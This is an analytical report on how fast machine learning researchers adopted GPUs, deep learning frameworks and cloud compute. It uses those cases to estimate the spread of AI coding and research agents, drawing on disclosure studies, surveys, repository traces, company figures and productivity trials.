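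Most researchers in 2016 probably used a single machine with fewer than eight GPUs, so MXNet offered them little that they needed. But if the explanation counts only the gains researchers care about, it is harder to use to predict adoption, because the best evidence of which gains they care about is the tools they chose.

Researchers may adopt a tool faster when its benefits show up in published results. Contest scores showed the benefits of GPUs but not of automatic differentiation, which fits the much faster adoption of GPUs. PyTorch is the clearest counterexample, since it spread quickly without making anyone's networks more accurate. CNTK is another, since Microsoft's speech researchers published famous results with it, and other researchers evidently admired those results without adopting the framework.

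The difficulty of switching can explain why so few academics use TPUs. A PyTorch user had to change frameworks or rely on conversion software to use one. Every new chip also needs its own fast routines for common operations, and Horace He estimated that the existing libraries of such routines took thousands of hours of work. Programs can run much more slowly where no suitable routine exists. He cited a finding that capsule networks, an unusual kind of network, ran about a hundred times slower on GPUs than they could have.

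But ease of switching didn't help Chainer, which a Python programmer could learn about as easily as PyTorch. It didn't help Swift for TensorFlow either, though its team tried to make switching easy by letting users call their Python libraries from Swift and convert their programs bit by bit. The ImageNet teams that gave up Fisher vectors for convolutional networks, on the other hand, had to replace their whole method. Researchers seem willing to make even a difficult switch when they would otherwise lose to competitors.

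Another possibility is that tools spread quickly when one person can adopt them without asking anybody. For example, Air Street Press projects 998 mentions of Apple's chips in 2026 papers, about twice as many as for AMD, which makes data-centre chips to compete with Nvidia's. Apple doesn't sell a competing data-centre chip, but many researchers already have a Mac. The failed frameworks count against this explanation, because researchers could install them in minutes too, and could drop them just as easily.

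Shared code clearly helped PyTorch once it was ahead. The decision by Preferred Networks is unusually direct evidence of this, because the company could maintain its own framework and had strong reasons to keep it, but switched to get access to other people's research. However, TensorFlow had far more published code in 2017 and still lost, which counts against shared code as an explanation for why some tools spread faster.

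Price played some part in the spread of GPUs, since a student could afford a gaming card capable of competitive training. It can't explain much about which frameworks spread, because PyTorch was free but so were Chainer, CNTK, MXNet and Swift for TensorFlow. Researchers also don't simply choose the cheapest option, as free Colab sessions never replaced university clusters.

Who controls the budget may matter more. A student can install a framework alone but needs someone else to pay the monthly bill for cloud compute, and most of the academics surveyed in 2024 had no cloud budget. But when the people in charge want a change, they can make it much faster than thousands of separate decisions would. Facebook's engineers, for example, moved to PyTorch quickly once the company had decided to.

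The last possible explanation is student turnover, because new students arrive without old habits or old code. In the 2013 ImageNet competition, 20 of the 24 teams were new, which supports this explanation. It also looks plausible for PyTorch. If a doctorate takes five years, every new student starts with the new tool and nobody else ever switches, the tool's share among students rises by 20 percentage points a year and takes four years to go from 10% to 90%. PyTorch's takeover time at the five conferences was similar, at 3.6 years.

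Yet returning authors who switched frameworks account for nearly the whole change in share there, so turnover explains little of it. Turnover and switching can produce the same speed, so the cause can't be inferred from a takeover time alone. Turnover may have mattered more for companies. Horace He expected graduating students to take PyTorch with them into industry, where TensorFlow was still ahead, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the later change came from new employees.

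### Too few cases

These cases can't show how much each cause mattered. Eight possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and this report compares only about a dozen tools. The causes also tend to occur together. AlexNet offered a large gain, a public result, an affordable chip and, soon afterwards, free code, so we can't tell which of the four were needed for other teams to adopt GPUs.

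The failures of Chainer, CNTK, MXNet and Swift for TensorFlow are closer to one observation than to four, because all four competed with TensorFlow and PyTorch in overlapping years, and at most one or two frameworks could win. There may also be important causes that aren't among the eight. Horace He pointed out that Google promoted TensorFlow partly to help its cloud business, which gave Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia a reason to support PyTorch, the only serious alternative. That rivalry may explain some of PyTorch's success.

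Chainer and PyTorch come closest to a controlled comparison. Both were free Python frameworks with eager execution that one person could install. But PyTorch had Facebook's backing, ran faster on some networks, came out when more people were training neural networks, and could attract researchers who already used Torch. Any of these differences, or luck in the first few months, might explain why PyTorch spread more widely.

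## How far AI research assistants have spread so far

Most papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, disclosed some use of a language model, though usually only to polish the text. By August 2026, at least half of OpenAI's research staff were using coding agents every day. There is much less evidence about how ordinary machine learning researchers use these tools in their experiments, and even less about whether the tools help them finish research sooner.

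### Four levels of use

Much of the disagreement about how widely AI research assistants have spread comes from mixing up four levels of use:

| Level | What it means | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The researcher could use an assistant today | Accounts and licences |
| Regular use | She uses one for research at least once a week | Surveys, vendors' logs |
| Delegation | She hands over whole tasks and checks the results | Logs, traces in code |
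| Faster research | She finishes comparable projects in less time | Randomised trials |

A student with a free ChatGPT account has access to an AI research assistant. If she pastes error messages into it every week, she is a regular user. If she asks an agent to repeat an experiment on three more datasets and comes back later for the results, she is delegating. But her paper may still take as long as before, because she has to wait for GPUs, check the agent's work and decide what to try next.

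The tools also arrived in stages. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next few lines of code as a programmer types. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used chatbots from 2023 to 2025 to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors.

A coding agent can edit files and run programs itself, so the user doesn't have to copy anything. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of software projects on GitHub, dates the first such agents to 2024 and their rapid spread to 2025. Anthropic released a beta of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 and made it generally available in May, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

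Research agents attempt a larger part of a project, such as proposing a hypothesis and testing it. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026) had catalogued 139 code repositories and 101 papers about such agents by 10 June 2026. A later search found 962 repositories created after that date, of which 319 passed an automatic filter. These numbers show how many people are building research agents, which could be quite different from how many use them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

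The adoption lag for "AI assistants" could therefore be measured from 2021, 2022, 2025 or 2026. A researcher who started using Claude Code in May 2026 did so one year after its general release but five years after the first widely known assistant for programmers.

### What authors disclose

The largest body of evidence about machine learning researchers comes from their own papers. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) used a language model to find and classify statements about AI use in papers from ICLR and from EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The last row of the table is the product of their figures.

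| | ICLR 2026 | EMNLP 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 19,525 submitted | 3,216 accepted |
| Papers with a disclosure | 64% | 40% |
| Disclosures that mention editing the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Disclosures that mention writing or editing code | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| All papers that disclose help with code | about 10% | about 9% |

The share that disclosed help with code is surely lower than the share that had it. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer science researchers to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose different uses of AI. Help with code scored 2.96, close to the middle, so many authors probably didn't mention it. The respondents thought disclosure was more necessary when the AI did most of the work, which suggests that routine help is especially likely to go undisclosed.

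The 64% may overstate or understate actual use. One disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It denied any use of AI in the ideas, methods or experimental design, but 95 unrelated groups are unlikely to have used their models in exactly the same way, so some authors evidently treat the statement as a formality. Others may have used a model and included no statement, since neither conference enforced its policy strictly.

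The difference between 40% and 64% also isn't evidence of growth, because the two figures aren't comparable. ICLR encouraged authors to put a disclosure in a separate section of the paper, while EMNLP also let them use a submission checklist. One sample consists of accepted papers and the other of all submissions. Both sets of authors did most of their work before the end of 2025, so their papers can't show how much machine learning researchers delegated in 2026.

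### Text that models wrote

Researchers have also looked for signs of language models in the text of papers, which doesn't depend on authors' honesty. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) statistically estimated how much of the text in arXiv computer science papers came from a model, and used a commercial detector, Pangram, to flag individual papers.

| Computer science papers on arXiv | 2023 | 2025 |
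|---|---|---|
| Model-written text, ordinary papers | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Model-written text, review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary papers flagged by Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Review papers flagged by Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |

The use of LLMs to write computer science papers has clearly risen, but its level is uncertain. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists an estimate of 7% for computer science papers in November 2023, while *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites an estimate of up to 35% for the period to January 2024. The fivefold gap is too large to attribute to two months of growth, and the estimates were made with different methods on different parts of the papers. Estimates for September 2024 are closer together, at 20% to 23%.

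Detectors may miss light editing, which is what most ICLR authors disclosed. This would explain why 64% of ICLR submissions mentioned AI while a detector flagged only 23% of ordinary computer science papers from the same year. Conference rules can also change how authors use AI. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. If more conferences did this, model-written text could become rarer while researchers increasingly used agents for their experiments.

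The text of a paper shows little about how the research was done. An author may write every sentence herself after an agent has run all the experiments, or she may run the experiments herself and have an agent write the paper.

### What surveys add

The ICML conference surveyed its 2026 reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that 662 reviewers said they had used a language model, and 636 of them named at least one tool. ChatGPT received 53% of the mentions, Claude 23% and Google's Gemini 15%. Where reviewers specified their kind of access, only 7% of mentions were of free versions. Access is therefore probably not much of an obstacle for these users, but their answers don't show what share of all reviewers use language models.

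ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers used a language model after agreeing to a complete ban, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with them. These reviewers had to review in return for submitting their own work, so they had a good deal to lose. Perhaps they broke the ban from habit or lack of time.

There is more data on academics in other fields. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed 506 people, almost all in the United States, who already used generative AI for programming. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62%, GitHub Copilot for 12% and Claude, not counting Claude Code, for 4%. Most therefore worked mainly with a chat assistant, even though coding agents were available. Only 29% regularly wrote unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically, so many would have trouble verifying a large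 piece of code written by AI.

In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, over 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). Anthropic, which ran the survey, found that 39% of economists used a coding agent more than once a week, compared with 4% to 6% of researchers in education, communication and public health. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used one at least weekly, and the rate was lower among tenured professors.

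Machine learning researchers program more than most economists do, so their share is probably above 39%, though there seems to be no comparable survey of them.

### Traces of agents in code

Coding agents often leave traces in the projects they work on. Claude Code, for instance, adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to each saved change. Projects may also contain files of instructions for agents. *Agentic Much?* looked for such traces in 128,018 GitHub projects and found them in 22% to 29% by 21 February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), a follow-up on newly created projects, found adoption more than twice as high as in the original sample.

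In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026. He found files of instructions for agents in 26% of them, and in 60% of the 89 most popular. Projects about language models and agents were over-represented among the projects with these files. This is a hint that people who work on AI adopt agents sooner, but many such projects are products and tools whose developers don't write research papers.

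The figures for scientific software are far lower. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) detected agents in only 58 of 18,247 repositories, or 0.32%. Scientists may well adopt agents more slowly than other programmers, but a roughly seventyfold difference is hard to believe. The paper found 332,693 agent commits (saved changes) in its entire collection of public code, whereas the study of Claude's co-author lines found almost 7.8 million from a single tool over 13 months. The paper's count must have missed many commits or ended earlier.

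Which agents a study finds also depends on the traces it uses. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared its count of commits with another count based on pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). The pull request count missed 79% of the projects where the commit count found Claude Code, while the commit count missed essentially all the projects that used Codex, OpenAI's agent.

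All these studies count a project as an adopter even if only one contributor tried an agent once. On the other hand, they miss private code, where much machine learning research takes place, and code that a researcher copied from a chat window. A better study would start from the repositories that accompany machine learning papers and compare each year's projects separately, though it would still miss agents that leave no trace.

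### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies that build the assistants have published the most detailed figures, all from their own records. These companies profit if others believe the tools are useful. Their staff also get new models first and face none of the budget limits of a university group.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because some of the remaining lines were also generated automatically. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

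Anthropic has also rated how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the third level, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at the fourth, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at the fourth level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when over 90% of the work was at the third level or above. None of it was fully autonomous.

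This index comes closer to measuring delegation than a line count, but it involves much more judgement. Anthropic compiled it from internal documents and Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. If the raters distinguished "collaborates" from "leads" slightly differently, the 26% figure could change a lot.

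OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) ranks the company's research staff by their use of coding agents. The median researcher used them modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August used them every day and consumed over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The heaviest tenth of users each consumed more than $7,000 a day.

Those numbers give a date for daily use by half of a stated group, which most of the evidence lacks. The group, at OpenAI, reached that level between January and August 2026, within about 18 months of Claude Code's beta release. Half of the group had reached modest use earlier. The group includes people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, so the date for those who run experiments could differ somewhat. A university researcher could hardly afford to match the heaviest users, since $7,000 a day would buy a $30,000 H100 in less than a week.

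OpenAI also calculated that in mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. However, an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of human work, and one person can run several agents at once. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work.

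### Takeover times for code

Google has reported that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026. The log-odds of AI's share rose from −1.10 to +1.10 in a year and a half, or 1.46 per year. At that rate, the takeover time (from a 10% share to 90%) is 4.39 / 1.46, or about 3.0 years.

For Anthropic the calculation needs an assumption, because "low single digits" isn't a number. If the share was 3% in February 2025 and 80% in May 2026, the log-odds rose by

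$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}-\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} = 1.386-(-3.476) = 4.862$$

in 1.25 years. That is 3.89 per year and gives a takeover time of about 1.1 years. Starting from 1% would give 0.9 years, and starting from 5% would give 1.3. The table adds takeover times for two of the series above.

| Series | First share | Last share | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer science papers flagged by Pangram | 2.7% (2023) | 23.3% (2025) | 3.7 years |
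| GitHub projects with agent traces | 15–19% (October 2025) | 22–29% (February 2026) | about 3 years |
| New code at Google | 25% (October 2024) | 75% (April 2026) | 3.0 years |
| Merged code at Anthropic | 3%, assumed (February 2025) | 80% (May 2026) | 1.1 years |

The first two series are still well below 50%, so their takeover times depend on the assumption that the shares will approach 100%. The two company series don't follow a logistic curve very well. Google's share took about a year to go from 25% to 50%, but only about half a year from 50% to 75%. Anthropic's rose faster at first. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, but the fitted curve gives only about half at that date. The spokesperson may have used a broader definition of code than the one behind the May figure.

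A more basic problem is that the share of code written by AI does not measure the share of researchers who use it. Suppose that every engineer in a company used to write the same amount of code, and that a third of them adopt agents and now produce eight times as much, all of it written by AI. The agents then write 8/3 of the company's old total and everyone else writes 2/3, so AI accounts for 80% of the code even though only a third of the engineers use it.

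By Anthropic's own figures, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged per day in 2024. Some of that fifth came from Claude or other automatic tools, so engineers probably write less by hand than they used to. But Claude's share rose mostly through code added on top of the old volume, rather than through Claude replacing what people wrote before.

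These series also mix adoption with improvement in the models. Anthropic cites tests of how long a software task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. The length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. An engineer who used an assistant every day throughout that period would have been a regular user from the start, but could have handed over far more work at the end. If all engineers produce equal amounts, then

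$$\text{AI's share of code} = \text{share of engineers who use it} \times \text{AI's share of their code}.$$

Google's 25% could mean that all its engineers got a quarter of their code from AI, or that half of them got half. The rise to 75% could be due entirely to better models, or partly to new users. Hybrid corn also improved, but Griliches counted the acres planted with it, so a better hybrid raised his count only if farmers planted more of it.

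### When more code doesn't mean faster research

In the best-known test of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers, it slowed them down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published this randomised trial of 16 developers in July 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had done so by about 20%.

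These developers had access to the tools and used them, mostly chat and agent features from early 2025, but didn't finish sooner. The trial was small, and it tested people on projects where their own knowledge was especially valuable. It doesn't show how quickly a machine learning researcher would finish a new experiment with a 2026 model. Its most lasting result may be that the developers misjudged their own speed, because so many claims about AI and productivity come from asking people how much faster they are.

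In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought developers had probably become faster with AI since early 2025. It couldn't measure by how much because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, so the results may be missing the tasks on which AI helped most. As AI tools become part of everyday work, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them for a comparison.

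Self-reported gains are far larger. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) had criticised the use of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It cited the survey's sample size and framing, among other problems, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

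Output can also grow faster at one stage than at the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, they would be doing more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra work may have improved the software without leading to more releases, but much of it probably waited for someone to review, test or finish it.

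Anthropic describes the same problem in its own work, where human review of code has become a bottleneck. The company refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction $p$ of a project becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a researcher spends 30% of a project writing code and an agent makes that part ten times as fast. The whole project then goes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37 times as fast. Instantaneous coding would raise this only to about 1.43. She would gain more if the agent could also run the experiments and analyse the results, so delegating whole tasks matters more than getting help with code.

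OpenAI's researchers seem to be running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power also grew, so the increase isn't due to agents alone. OpenAI also expects overall research progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggest.

Anthropic has described one project in which agents clearly got further than people. In April 2026 it gave them an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do with correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models,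 and somebody still had to find out why.

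## What the earlier cases suggest about lags for AI research assistants

More than half of machine learning researchers probably use an AI assistant regularly by now. If the share who delegate whole tasks to agents grows as fast as GPU and PyTorch use did, it should pass half between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2029. The range is wide because nobody has measured the current share and the earlier changes differed fourfold in speed. The estimate also assumes that agents will succeed, although most frameworks did not.

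### A worked estimate

Among machine learning researchers, the shortest takeover time in the earlier cases was 1.3 years, for GPUs in the ImageNet contest. The longest was 5.4 years, for PyTorch at ICML. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so going from 10% to 50% takes half of the takeover time, or about 0.7 to 2.7 years. From any other starting share $p$, the time to reach one half is

$$t = \frac{T}{4.39}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

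There is little left to predict about regular use. About three years after ChatGPT came out, researchers disclosed using a language model in 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions. Most had used it only to polish their text, and a disclosure doesn't show weekly use, but probably at least half of researchers are now regular users. If so, the rise from 10% to 50% took less than three years, which is consistent with the estimate but only a weak test of it.

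Delegation is at an earlier stage, except at the companies that build the agents. Half of OpenAI's research staff were using coding agents every day in August 2026. The starting share for everyone else is a guess. In early 2026, agents had left traces in roughly a quarter of GitHub projects, and 39% of economists in Anthropic's survey used a coding agent more than once a week. Neither figure measures how many machine learning researchers hand over whole tasks, so the table uses several starting shares.

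| Share who delegate today | Time to half, fastest case | Time to half, slowest case | Date, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 years | 2.7 years | mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| 25% | 0.3 years | 1.4 years | early 2027 to early 2028 |
| 40% | 0.1 years | 0.5 years | late 2026 to spring 2027 |

Both ends of the range are unreliable. The 1.3-year figure mostly reflects newcomers to a contest, and the 5.4-year figure is based on so few papers that the true value could be anywhere from 3 to 23 years. If it were 23 years, even a starting share of 25% would take almost six years to reach half.

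The formula also assumes that every researcher will eventually delegate. PyTorch levelled off at about 70% of research repositories. If delegation levels off there too, it would take 0.8 to 3.3 years to go from 10% to 50% of all researchers, so this assumption matters less than the other two.

The most serious problem is that takeover time can be measured only for tools that succeeded, and most frameworks never reached half of research papers. Agents as a category look more likely to be widely adopted than any single framework did in 2016, because several large companies sell them and they already have many users, but the same isn't true of any particular agent.

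### What could shorten the lag

A researcher who starts using an agent can keep her old code, because the agent edits her existing PyTorch project, and her collaborators don't have to change anything. Moving from TensorFlow to PyTorch meant rewriting programs. Google was still training its 2014 contest winner on CPUs, probably because its software already worked there. Established groups had the most to redo in those cases, so they should find agents easier to adopt than GPUs or PyTorch.

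She can also start without asking anyone, as PyTorch's users could but most prospective cloud users could not. Even so, colleagues seem to matter a great deal. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. The odds that an engineer tried GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, were about three times as high when over a quarter of their colleagues under the same second-level manager used it as when none did. The odds were 82% higher for engineers whose own manager used it.

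This is close to the imitation that the logistic curve assumes, although people in the same part of a company also share projects and get the same encouragement. Members of a research group share code and meet often, so agents could spread quickly within a laboratory and much more slowly between laboratories.

AI research assistants are also cheap to start using, just as gaming cards made GPU training affordable for students. But Chainer and MXNet were free and still failed, so a low price removes an obstacle to adoption without guaranteeing it.

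The last advantage, that the tool can do some of the work of its own adoption, has no real precedent. An agent can read an unfamiliar project, install what is missing and write the instruction file that it will later use. Researchers learning CUDA had no such help from the tool itself. Agents may also make it easier to switch between other tools, for example by translating an old TensorFlow model into PyTorch, but a researcher would still have to check that the translation behaves like the original.

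Learning to use AI for one task may make it easier to use for others. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that experienced users apply it to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs include tasks where AI use is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that workers make the effort to learn once and then find further uses. If researchers behave the same way, today's regular users will start delegating without much further effort.

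In the Microsoft data, engineers who had used Copilot in their editors on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the command-line agent than engineers who had never used Copilot there. But earlier Copilot users had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing after they tried the agent. A researcher who is happy pasting code from a chat window may likewise try an agent and then go back to pasting.

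### What could lengthen it

Someone has to check an agent's work. Automatic differentiation also replaced work that people had done by hand, but its derivatives are exact, and a user who doubts one can compare it with finite differences in minutes. Experiments have no such quick test. If an agent lets test examples slip into the training data and produces an excellent score, a researcher could take as long to find the mistake as she would have taken to run the experiment herself.

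Researchers may not notice when they check too little. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that, among 868 scientists who program, those who accepted more lines of generated code at once tended to feel more productive. This feeling may reflect the amount of code generated more than its correctness. Careless researchers could then adopt AI assistants quickly, while careful ones take longer because they check the output.

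Readers can rarely tell from a published result whether an agent helped produce it, so agents have no equivalent of AlexNet's score. This probably makes little difference to how quickly researchers adopt them, because PyTorch spread quickly without one.

Budgets and confidentiality rules deserve more weight. Few of the academics surveyed in 2024 had a budget for cloud compute. Occasional use of an agent is cheap, but heavy use can be very expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report on Meta, where the heaviest user averaged 281 billion tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million.

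Whoever pays for an AI assistant can also withdraw it. Microsoft began giving engineers access to Claude Code in late 2025. Shortly after April 2026, it announced that most of them would lose their licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Engineers who had learned to work with one agent had to learn another.

Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for most machine learning researchers, who often train on public data, though it matters more for those who work with patients' records or a company's unreleased models. Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use AI less than one would expect from their tasks, and named privacy and compliance rules as possible reasons. Jobs with unexpectedly high use tended to give people more autonomy, and most academic researchers have a fair amount of it.

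Compute may be the tightest limit. Suppose an academic has four GPUs and each experiment occupies all of them for a day. She can run seven experiments a week no matter how many an agent prepares. The agent might choose better experiments or make them smaller, but writing code faster would help her little. Researchers at companies such as OpenAI, where computing power has been growing, may be less constrained.

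The advantages mostly help researchers start using AI assistants, but the obstacles mostly limit how much work they then delegate. Delegation should therefore spread fastest where an employer pays for the agents and has spare GPUs. At poorer universities, adoption may follow the pattern of cloud compute more than that of PyTorch. A single takeover time for the whole field could hide this difference.

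### Faster than the personal computer

The best evidence that generative AI spreads unusually fast comes from surveys of ordinary Americans. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) modelled their questions on a 1984 US government survey of computer use. In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming described this adoption as being as fast as the PC's in their working paper, and as faster in the later journal version. Generative AI's lead over the PC was clearer outside work, probably because a chatbot needs no new hardware or technical training.

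The comparison depends on the starting dates. Counting from GitHub's preview of Copilot in 2021 would give AI about three years, the same as the PC. But the 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals connected to machines that companies had owned for years, so fewer than 25% of workers were using PCs. On balance, AI seems to have spread faster than the PC, at least as measured by first use.

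Later growth has been much slower than extending the early curve would have predicted. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), the share of working-age adults who use generative AI outside work rose from 45.9% to 54.8% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That rate implies a takeover time of about 12 years, or about 7 if the share levels off at 70%.

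AI use is also low when measured by task. In four survey rounds up to May 2026, Bick and colleagues asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did with AI. For about two in five tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task used AI for it, but that share did not exceed 70% for any task. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least half used AI in fewer than 3% of tasks. People doing nearly the same work differ widely in their use of AI, and researchers probably do too.

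These surveys suggest a short lag before machine learning researchers use AI assistants regularly. They provide much less evidence about delegation, which requires people to change how they work.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the opposing case in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI's large effects to take decades even if models keep improving, because a new capability affects the world only after somebody has turned it into a useful product, individuals have learned to use it, and organisations have changed their procedures and rules. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access in a day, but it can't make them learn or reorganise any faster.

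Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The journal version of the survey gives a higher range for late 2024, 1% to 7%, which is still a small share of working time.

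Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast and leaves the bottlenecks unchanged. They mention scientific research as a field where competition can cancel out the gains. If every group uses AI to write twice as many papers but conferences accept the same number, science may be no better off even though researchers have adopted the tool.

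The history of research tools supports part of this argument. Cloud compute was technically easy to use, but grant rules, hidden campus costs and fixed budgets have held it back for well over a decade. PyTorch, by contrast, passed TensorFlow in about two years, because a research group could change its framework without changing much else. Similarly, a student usually doesn't need a new rule to hand an experiment to an agent. Decades therefore seems far too long an estimate for individual delegation, though it could be about right for changes in how universities train students or decide who gets credit for a discovery.

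Researchers at AI companies are the hardest case for the view that adoption is slow. Half of OpenAI's research staff went from at most modest use to daily use in under eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the slow view, think progress depends on feedback from real-world use, so slow adoption outside the lab also slows invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. If that scenario is closer to the truth, the most important lag is among a few thousand people who get new models first and have large budgets.

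Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves, though they expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to remain even then. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can spread gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones, so gradual effects don't prove that AI is normal. Similarly, agents could spread among researchers at the same rate as PyTorch and still change research far more, so takeover times from the earlier cases can't show how much agents will change research.

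### Electric motors and graphics cards

Electricity is a well-known example among economists of a technology that was used long before it brought large benefits. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used its history to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had power stations by 1881. In 1899, 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electricity powered half of factory machinery by about 1920, and the large productivity gains followed in the early 1920s. The rise from 5% to 50% over some twenty years implies a takeover time of about 30 years.

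Factory owners had to reorganise their factories to get most of the benefit of electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. History News Network describes buildings with many floors stacked around the engine, because machines could stand only where the belts reached. An owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor kept the same building and flow of work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) follows the change up to 1930, by which time motors drove individual machines. This saved energy, but the more important gain was higher output from the same labour and capital.

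Before 2012, most early GPU users ran the kind of small network they were already training on a CPU, only faster, much as factories first put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The large benefit came when researchers designed much bigger networks and trained them on a million labelled photographs. The many new contest teams of 2013 could start with that design, just as new factories could be designed around electric motors.

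There was no comparable delay after AlexNet, because others decided to buy GPUs after seeing the better results. But the error rate measures the quality of a network, and David was writing about output per worker. Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers produced more knowledge per year of work after adopting GPUs. The GPU case therefore shows an eight-year gap between first use and a major benefit, but it can't show whether productivity lagged behind adoption.

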